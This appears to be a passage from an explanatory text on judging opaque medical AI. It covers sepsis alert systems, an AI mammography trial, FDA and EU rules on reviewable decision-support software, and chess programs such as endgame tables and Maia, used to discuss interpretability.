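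She can investigate by changing the record and asking again, as with any opaque model, but one repeat isn't enough. In Everett's trial, the AI sometimes gave different diagnoses to clinicians who had pasted in the same case. If she deletes the blindness from the record and the answer changes, the deletion may not be the cause, so she would need to run both versions several times and compare how often each diagnosis comes up.

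## Sepsis warnings and breast screening as opaque systems judged by results

To check whether a diagnosis depends on one fact in the record, a physician may have to run the model many times. A hospital can instead test a system on thousands of patients, then let clinicians use it without knowing how it reaches each answer. Several American hospitals have done this with systems that warn of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages the body's own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many milder illnesses.

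### Sepsis Watch and TREWS

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using a system called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network designed for measurements that arrive over time. Every hour, it calculates a risk between 0 and 1 for each patient from their history, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, this is the risk that the patient will meet Duke's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. A separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet that definition.

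These warnings go to a nurse on the hospital's rapid response team rather than directly to emergency physicians, because an earlier alert system at Duke had worn staff out with alarms and hadn't improved outcomes. The nurse watches a tablet that shows each patient as a card. Black cards are for patients who meet the criteria, and red cards are for those at high risk. The nurse phones the emergency physician about each black or red card, and a patient goes on the treatment list only after the physician has confirmed the diagnosis. On an average day there were about 14 black cards and 7 red ones, in a department with around 200 visits.

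Duke's clinical leaders were willing to give up interpretability for better predictions. Sepsis has many causes, but treatment is largely the same for all of them, so knowing why the network raised an alert would rarely change what the physician did next. They relied on testing instead of explanations. The system ran silently on live data for three months, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 of its high-risk cases three days after each prediction.

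Sendak and colleagues don't report whether patients did better. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, says treatment improved, but its figures, such as 62% of patients getting antibiotics within three hours, date from before the launch.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the second system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield et al., 2022) describes its use at a 285-bed community hospital. TREWS also learns a risk score from patterns in patients' records, but its alerts go to the clinicians treating the patient. A physician opens the TREWS page and confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives.

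The page offers a simple post hoc explanation. It lists the measurements in the model and puts a star beside the most important ones. The program chooses these by replacing each value with the average for all patients and measuring how much the predicted risk changes. Clinicians had little time to explore this feature.

TREWS also waits for a sign of organ damage before it alerts anyone. Clinicians asked for this so they could verify a warning at the bedside. It probably shortens the lead time, although Henry and colleagues don't say by how much. In data from five hospitals over two years, TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

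### Prompt alerts or prompt staff

The main evidence that TREWS helps patients is a prospective study of 6,877 people with sepsis at the five hospitals, all of whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. The study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those who waited longer. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for how sick the patients were, prompt confirmation was associated with a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower, or 18.7% lower in relative terms. These figures imply death rates of about 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it, a difference of one death for every 30 patients.

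Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones, not hospitals with TREWS against hospitals without it. Nobody assigned the response times at random, and Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients who waited may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have harmed them with or without the alert. Roy Adams, one of the researchers, told Freethink that the team had controlled for as many factors as possible and that such conditions had little effect on how providers responded.

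That answer deals with the staffing problem reasonably well, but a physician's own suspicion is harder to adjust for. A physician who already suspects sepsis when the alert appears will confirm the alert at once, but she would have ordered antibiotics just as quickly without it. Her patient then counts as a success for prompt confirmation even though TREWS contributed nothing. A recent commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, calls this work a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is a stronger claim than the design can support.

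Randomly assigning some patients or wards to have alerts would separate the two effects. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that did something like this with a different system. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. Only three of the 11 studies in that review looked at what happened to treatment or patients once alerts were in use.

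### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model had an AUC of 0.63, well below what Epic had claimed. It caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them, miss 44, and flag about 159 patients who didn't have sepsis. In total, it would flag nearly a fifth of all patients, as MedCity News (2021) reported. The model's alerts caught only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed.

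The Michigan team accepted that Epic's analysis contained no error, but the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* called imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital that judges a system by its results therefore needs to know how a correct answer was defined.

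An evaluation of a sepsis model also has to consider when the model made its predictions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a figure of 87% for one model's performance over a whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 63% when the researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The commentary describes these figures as shares of cases, but they are probably AUCs, in which case 53% is barely better than guessing. The model seems to have learned largely from what clinicians do when they suspect sepsis, and a warning is of little use to a physician who has already started treatment.

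Epic's first model was a logistic regression, the same type that the pneumonia researchers chose because they could read and correct it, so this case isn't simply about opaque AI. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's replacement model, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read, on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new model did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

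This doesn't isolate how much performance is lost by making a model readable, because Epic also changed the design to address earlier criticisms, such as the use of antibiotics as an input, and each site tuned the new model to its own patients. Even the new model raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis patients, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

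### Breast screening in Sweden

This section's best evidence for an opaque system comes from mammography, because researchers randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that compared this practice with AI-supported reading.

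The AI system, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on the suspicious areas. The system gave no reasons for the scores or the marks. The counts below are from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

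| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The difference in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. An interim analysis had found that AI cut the number of readings radiologists did by 44%.

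Cancers that appear between screenings matter most, because they are often aggressive. There were 12% fewer of them with AI, but the true effect could be from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was at most 20% worse on this measure.

The higher detection rate may also overstate the benefit to patients. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have come to light within two years. Some are likely to be dangerous cancers caught early. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, and finding those raises the detection rate without helping the patient. Later screening rounds should show how many there were of each.

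No group in the trial saw reasons with the AI's advice, so the trial can't show whether reasons would have helped. The radiologists still used their own judgment. A mark on a mammogram, like the box around a broken rib in the chest X-ray experiment, shows the radiologist where to look, and she can then judge the spot for herself. The trial supports using an opaque system to direct experienced readers' attention, with at least one of them still looking at each mammogram.

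### The comparison with aspirin

The philosopher Alex John London defended this way of judging medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), before most of these results existed. He starts from the older ideal that an expert system should justify its advice by the causes and principles known in its field. MYCIN's tetracycline rule fell short of that ideal, and London argues that medicine often does too. Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies mood, but they use both drugs because patients who take them do better.

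London adds that medicine's causal theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment that makes sense in theory may still fail. If explanations are such weak evidence, requiring them when they make a system less accurate could lead to deaths. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which testing has shown it to be reliable.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, makes a related argument against relying on explanations of individual predictions. A heat map may show that the relevant part of a lung influenced a model's prediction, but not whether the model detected fluid there or the edge of a rib. The physician assumes that it detected what she would have looked for, so the map reassures her without giving her grounds for confidence. Ghassemi and her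 colleagues recommend thorough testing on new patients instead, and think explanations are more useful to developers looking for faults in a model.

In the experiments on skin disease and chest X-rays, explanations seldom helped anyone reject wrong advice, which mostly supports judging opaque systems by their results. But those experiments tested post hoc explanations, so they aren't evidence against models that people can read directly, which Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

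### What average accuracy leaves out

One objection is that average accuracy doesn't tell a clinician how accurate a system is likely to be for a particular patient. Suppose a system is right for 95% of 900 patients with common conditions and 45% of 100 patients with rare ones, which is 90% overall. A physician who knows only the overall figure will trust the system far too much when a patient has a rare condition. Drug trials have the same weakness, so researchers report results for subgroups, and they can do the same for AI.

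A second objection is that hospitals and patients change. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a prediction depends on how staff record observations, which tests they order and when. To catch 60% of sepsis patients with Epic's new model, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases.

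Mammography systems have the same problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's system live at 12 British sites, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset its threshold. The software also changes. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. The newer version did better, but a hospital that installs it is not using quite the system that the trial tested.

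Neither objection is really an argument for explanations. In both the British and the American studies, researchers discovered the problem by comparing predictions with outcomes at each site, and a physician reading reasons for one prediction at a time probably would not have noticed it. The objections do show that testing has to be local and ongoing. This is expensive, and hospitals often install sepsis models without doing it.

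Hidden bias is a better reason to want a readable model. The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective would have passed a test on new patients from the same hospitals, because those with asthma had received the same intensive care. Someone had to read the rule to see that it was dangerous. Similarly, a physician who saw antibiotics among the inputs to Epic's first model could have guessed that its predictions partly reflected her colleagues' suspicions. Duke's network also uses antibiotics and test orders, because they made its predictions more accurate. It therefore needs testing on patients whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis.

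Researchers can also look for bias without reading the model. Wong and colleagues compared the new Epic model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those that the groups' differing rates of sepsis could explain. A check like this finds only the problems that someone has thought to look for, while reading a model can also reveal unexpected ones.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) make the practical argument that clinicians may prefer a system they can understand to a more accurate opaque one, so the more accurate system might go unused and help no patients. They also argue that the benefits of a prediction depend on how physicians and patients interpret it. Asking clinicians would show whether they do in fact refuse opaque systems.

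### What clinicians ask for

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. None of them fully understood the machine learning behind it, and some wrongly believed it only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. They used it anyway, and said understanding its logic in a particular case wouldn't change their decision. They came to trust it from watching how it behaved with different patients, from colleagues' recommendations, and from published studies. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study looked "like the patients that I'm treating."

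This is only limited evidence against the prediction that clinicians will reject opaque systems, because all 20 worked at one hospital, where they could question the developers and ask for changes. They could also examine the patient before acting on an alert, and many relied on this. One physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see." When asked what would persuade them to act before any symptoms appeared, they mentioned clinical trials, or having dismissed an alert for a patient who then turned out to have sepsis.

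Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found a similar preference among the clinicians, who wanted to know how to use an output and what to do about it. The AI experts concentrated on technical details and performance figures. The clinicians largely left it to their institutions to decide whether a system deserved trust, but said they got little legal or organisational support when the system was uncertain or wrong.

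These clinicians seem less interested in explanations than the physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey, who ranked them first. This may be because MYCIN recommended a treatment, whereas a sepsis alert prompts a physician to check on a patient.

### Performance on similar cases

A hospital could also tell the physician how often the system has been right about patients like this one, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), an article for physicians, recommends this based on a study with 272 participants. Its abstract reports that information about the system's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, while stating its overall accuracy did not.

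Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), who published the study a year earlier in *Beyond Predictions*, recruited American adults rather than physicians, using Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Each participant looked at 40 people's details, such as age, education and working hours, and guessed whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers chose this task partly because, unlike medical diagnosis, it needs no expertise.

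The AI was right about 32 of the 40. To calculate its accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, for example 82.5%.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
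| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also scored slightly higher than the AI's own 80%, which is unusual, but by at most one answer in 40. Despite its title, *Beyond Confidence Scores* found that an ordinary confidence score worked at least as well as the record on similar cases.

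The original results don't support Gurney and colleagues' further claim that the record was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In those cases, people who saw the record were significantly more likely to follow the AI than people who saw only its prediction. They were slightly less likely to follow it than people who saw confidence scores, but not significantly so. When the record was low, it did help people reject wrong predictions. The size of this benefit depends partly on how Behzad and colleagues chose the examples, because they made the record low for half of the AI's mistakes and misleadingly high for the other half.

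A medical version would also have to define "similar". A 70-year-old with a fever and kidney disease could be grouped with other 70-year-olds, kidney patients or people with a fever, and the system's accuracy may differ between these groups. A narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer patients. If the system was right about 8 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%.

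Even a good record only helps a physician decide how much weight to give the advice. If the laboratory has mixed up two blood samples, the system's record on similar patients will look as good as before. To find the mistake, she needs to know that the alert depended on the blood test, which the stars on the TREWS page could show her if she has time to look.

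## The legal test of whether a physician can review the basis of advice

In the United States, whether a physician can review the basis of a system's advice helps determine whether the government regulates the system. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that a device is safe and effective before a company sells it, but software that isn't a device avoids this requirement. Failing the test doesn't ban a product, so in effect a company can either show physicians the basis for the software's advice or accept FDA oversight.

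### The four conditions

To escape regulation as a device, software must meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes and interprets. In plain words:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or repeated measurements such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
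- It supports the decisions of a health professional, not a patient, and doesn't replace her judgment.
- The company intends it to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The independent-review condition depends on what the company intends the software to make possible. The Act doesn't require proof that physicians actually review anything.

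The FDA recommends that companies meet this condition by telling the physician the software's purpose, the patients it is for and the information it uses. They should describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should show relevant facts about the individual patient and any missing or unexpected data. These are recommendations, and a company may meet the condition in another way.

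Most of this information is about the system as a whole. A physician could learn that the developers had tested a model on thousands of people like her patient without learning why the model flagged him. The model doesn't have to be interpretable. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA official Brendan O'Leary said that even deep neural networks can meet the conditions.

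But the FDA also expects some explanation of the individual recommendation. One of its examples is software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, which uses the patient's record and written mammography report to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA would still treat it as a device, because the company doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, describe the data in enough detail to show whether the results apply elsewhere, or identify the key variables behind each recommendation. For an opaque model, a list of key variables would usually be a post hoc explanation, and the FDA doesn't ask companies to test whether it is faithful to the model.

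### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA first published final guidance on these conditions in September 2022. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added restrictions that weren't in the law. The FDA issued a revised version on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. The table compares the new version with the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022).

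| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Device | FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk score | Device | FDA won't enforce device rules for some non-urgent scores |
| Urgent decision | Device, because it directs the physician and leaves no time for review | Device, because it leaves no time for review |
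| Image analysis | Device | Device |
| Account of the algorithm | Summary of its logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |

In 2022 the FDA preferred lists because it thought people were more likely to accept a single answer without considering alternatives. But in Spitzer's experiment with GPT-4, radiologists followed wrong advice much more often when they saw a ranked list than when they saw a single diagnosis. This is only one experiment, but it gives little reason to treat a list as a safeguard.

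FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the new position on single recommendations "a bit confusing". The FDA still says that software fails the test if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment, but it won't enforce the device rules if no other option is "clinically appropriate", a term it doesn't define. If the software rules out the alternatives, the physician needs to check that step too, but she sees only one recommendation and has nothing to compare it with.

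The FDA now also asks companies to avoid overloading physicians with information and to put the most useful details first. This is sensible, since few physicians will read a technical report between patients, but it gives companies more freedom to decide what physicians see first.

Software that analyzes medical images counts as a device however well its output is explained. The retinal scan system at Moorfields would be a device under either version, even though clinicians can check its map of the tissue. Most experiments on explanations in medicine have therefore tested software that doesn't qualify for this exemption.

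### A drug adviser and a sepsis score

Suppose a program reads a patient's cholesterol level, age and sex from the record and lists suitable drugs from a clinical guideline. A single laboratory result counts as medical information, and the program gives a physician several options for a decision that can wait. The program passes the test if it also names the guideline and its date, shows which criteria the patient meets, and flags any missing information. If the program has applied the guideline wrongly, the physician can look it up and find the mistake without knowing anything about the program's code.

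A sepsis score fails the test. The FDA's list of devices includes software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm, because the software gives a specific diagnostic output and the decision is too urgent for an independent review. A score that uses frequent measurements may also fail because the FDA treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern.

Software can fail the test for these reasons even if a person can read the model. Epic's first sepsis model, a logistic regression, would fail. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* notes that the FDA has dropped its 2022 exclusion of risk scores. *Clinical Decision Support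 Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) confirms that urgency still counts against finding that a physician can independently review the advice.

MYCIN's advice on meningitis would probably fail the test for the same reason, even though its explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful. A physician can't question a program for long while a patient with meningitis waits for antibiotics. A similar program might pass for a less urgent infection, since one of the FDA's 2026 examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use.

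At the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak, the Sepsis Watch paper's first author, asked whether developers could predict further ahead to give physicians time to read the literature and decide for themselves. O'Leary replied that there was no single cut-off, because what counts as urgent depends on the condition and the setting. Predicting further ahead to satisfy the legal test could make the score less accurate.

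### Whether a language model's reasons would count

The FDA's guidance doesn't discuss the reasons a language model writes for its advice. Those reasons couldn't help GPT-4 qualify in Spitzer's experiment, because it was analysing CT and MRI images. The system in Everett's trial would have a better chance of qualifying, because it worked from written cases and listed evidence for and against each diagnosis.

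Whether a physician can review the basis of a recommendation depends on what "basis" means. It could mean the evidence that supports the recommendation. If a model cites a current guideline and correctly matches it to the patient, the physician can review that evidence even if the model reached its answer in another way. "Basis" could also mean the process that produced the recommendation. In that case, a physician who reads the model's written reasoning might not be reviewing the basis, because that reasoning can differ from how the model reached its answer.

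The FDA's examples fit both meanings. It wants companies to identify the guidelines and studies they rely on, which are evidence, and it wants physicians to know the key variables that influenced a recommendation. Written reasons alone would therefore probably not be enough. The company would also have to describe the model's training data and test results well enough for a physician to judge whether they apply to her patients. This would be difficult for a general-purpose model trained on a huge amount of text, but easier for a system that retrieves passages from a fixed set of guidelines and links to them.

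### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has no equivalent exemption for software whose basis a physician can review. It imposes duties on high-risk systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device. That covers much of the software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the cholesterol program could fall outside FDA regulation and still be high-risk in Europe.

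Under Article 13, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 13 doesn't clearly require an explanation of every prediction. A hospital might be able to interpret a sepsis score correctly if it knew what the score predicted, how often it was right and for which patients.

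Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A physician who can't tell which warnings are wrong gains little from being able to reject them, so this duty also depends on what she can check.

Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision, who in medicine is usually the patient, a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation using the system. The right covers certain decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, if the decision significantly affects the person and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes emergency triage and decisions about access to public healthcare,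 but not medical diagnosis in general. Most patients who receive a diagnosis with AI support would therefore have no right to an explanation under this article.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
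| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains that the technical standards and the bodies that will assess products weren't ready. The law didn't change Article 86, which takes effect on August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, so patients probably can't rely on the right before then.

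Some medical systems may avoid the duties for much longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The European Commission can also limit duties under the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify where this applies.

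### Whether requiring explanations makes patients safer

In *Beware Explanations From AI in Health Care*, Boris Babic and colleagues (2021) argue against requiring explanations. They object that a physician who reads a post hoc explanation may think she understands the original model when she only understands a simpler imitation of it, and that such explanations can give different reasons for similar patients. Babic and colleagues also worry that requiring explanations would steer developers away from opaque models that are more accurate. They want regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness, using clinical trials where appropriate.

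The experiments on skin disease and chest X-rays support part of this argument, since explanations rarely helped people reject wrong advice. The American test could make the problem worse because it rewards explanations rather than just requiring them. A company that shows physicians a convincing basis for its advice may avoid FDA review. If physicians then miss most of the errors, patients lose the protection of that review and gain little from the explanations.

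However, the FDA limits this danger by continuing to regulate software for image analysis and urgent decisions. Much of what it wants companies to disclose is evidence from testing, which Babic and colleagues also value. Their objection is strong when an opaque model comes with a list of key variables, but weak when a program names the guideline it follows, because a physician can check the guideline directly.

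The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests to find out whether their software allows independent review. Such a test could give physicians a mix of right and wrong recommendations, each with its stated basis, and count how many of the wrong ones they reject. If they accepted nearly all the wrong ones, the company would have a hard time arguing that physicians could meaningfully review the advice.

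### Reasons a responsible physician can give

Defenders of explanations answer that a professional who is liable for a decision must be able to give reasons for it. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American physicians, similarly said in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for using AI and accountable for any harm. It said they should be ready to give a rationale for following a system's advice, and should record why if they depart from it. It also said that following the advice without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

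A physician therefore needs reasons for her own decision, which may differ from the system's reasons. If an AI system suggests a blood clot, she can justify treatment by pointing to a swollen calf and a scan, even if she doesn't know how the system reached its answer. When a warning comes before any symptoms, she may have only the system's track record to go on. London's comparison with aspirin would apply here, and that track record might be enough to easily justify a low-risk response, such as repeating a blood test.

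The record is not enough if the system has used the wrong facts, such as another patient's operation. The physician could find that mistake if she saw the inputs, even without an explanation of the calculation. Her responsibility is therefore a stronger reason to disclose the inputs than to require a post hoc explanation. If the company hides the inputs, it seems unfair to hold her responsible for an error she had no practical way to discover.

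The boards' position could also encourage overreliance, because agreeing with the system is less work on a busy shift. A physician who disagrees has to write down her reasons, while one who agrees only has to be ready to give them if asked.

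## Chess engines that play like people and engines that teach grandmasters

Chess players who disagree with an AI system find out which of them was right much sooner than physicians, who may never find out, because every chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and for about two decades computers have clearly played better than any person. Researchers can therefore use chess to measure how much strength a program loses by playing as people do, and to test whether experts can learn from a program that plays differently.

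Strength in chess is a number. The Elo rating system and its descendants raise a player's rating after a win and lower it after a loss, by more when the result is a surprise. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the weaker player can expect to score this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score 1/11 of the available points, or about 9%. With a gap of 1,000 points, the expected share is about 0.3%, equivalent to one win in 317 games. People of every level have played more than a billion games on the website Lichess, which records each move and both players' ratings. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) points out that researchers can use these records to give a program the same position that a person of known strength faced and compare their moves.

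### The human window

The British AI researcher Donald Michie used chess to work out what makes a program possible for people to follow. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, describe two extreme ways for a program to choose a move. The first is to look ahead, trying every move and every reply. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking just two moves ahead for each side means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, positions. The program could print them all as its reasons, but nobody could take them in. The second is to look up the best move in a huge table of positions, which leaves the program with no reasons to print. Michie called the region between these extremes the "human window", where a program uses no more calculation or stored data than a person could handle.

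van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, define the window by what a person can understand and what she can carry out. She can understand the look-ahead program, which contains little more than the rules of chess, but she can't do its calculations. She can easily look up a move in a table, but she can't understand why it is right. A program is in the window if she can do both.

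A chess program can search less by dividing the task into goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Suppose a win takes eight steps, with ten options at each. A full search covers 10⁸, or 100 million, lines. If an expert can name four goals, each two steps from the last, the program has to search only 4 × 10², or 400, lines.

Michie and Johnston write that "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency", and consider this acceptable because computers keep getting cheaper. But they mostly mean efficient use of the machine. A program built on goals may need more calculation than a lookup table and still play every move correctly. Cheaper computers wouldn't make up for a medical system that gave more wrong diagnoses because it had to be readable.

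Michie and Johnston also mention a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, possibly the one from Leeds. They say it couldn't explain its diagnoses, so doctors kept using it only under pressure from their superiors. However, most doctors in the eight-hospital study liked the Leeds system.

### Perfect play without reasons

In 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a table of this kind to a computing conference in Toronto. It covered the endgame of king and queen against king and rook, which the side with the queen can win from almost any position. Programs build such tables backwards from positions where the game is decided, finding the positions one move earlier, then those one move before that, until they have covered every position. Thompson's table had about four million entries. For the side with the rook, it always gave the move that postponed defeat the longest.

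Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to win with the queen against an endgame table that defended with the rook. They repeatedly failed, although every position they faced was winning. Players learn to keep the king and rook together in this endgame, but the table's moves often separated them and the defence still held. Berliner and Day wanted to know the ideas behind this defence. The only available explanation was that each move was in the table, which was faithful to how the moves were chosen but didn't help them in the next position.

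Berliner and Day had only a short time with the table. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) describe an expert who had the chance to study one. John Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, worked on two bishops against a knight. When they tested him, he had achieved "at least partial mastery" but had not mastered the whole endgame.

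They then moved to two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines from a table and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the difficulty of the problem had put the other ten off, though those grandmasters may have had other reasons for not replying.

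Michie was mainly concerned with machines that people have to supervise. Van Emden and Vellino describe a Dutch steel mill in the 1970s where a computer set the speeds of the rollers and human operators could overrule it. The operators couldn't make sense of what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to step in when it was controlling the mill better than they could. Once they had learned to stand back, they still couldn't tell good control from bad, and they failed to step in when they should have.

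### Maia

Training a program to predict what people will do can also make it more human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe Maia, which is based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search that tries out promising lines. Maia uses a similar network trained on human games and chooses moves without searching.

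The researchers trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band. The lowest band started at 1100 and the highest at 1900, and the average rating on the site was 1525. They tested how often each version predicted the move a person had made, using about 500,000 positions from each band. For comparison, they ran the same test on Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, and on Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

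| Program | Highest share of human moves matched | Players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, searching 1 step ahead | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, searching 15 steps ahead | 41.1% | 1900 |

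Chess websites usually create easier opponents by limiting how far an engine searches, but the weakened engine's mistakes differ from the ones people make. The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted human moves better than its weaker versions did for players of almost every level, including fairly weak players. Maia was better than Leela even at predicting large errors. Adding a small search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

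No program could get close to 100% on this test, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

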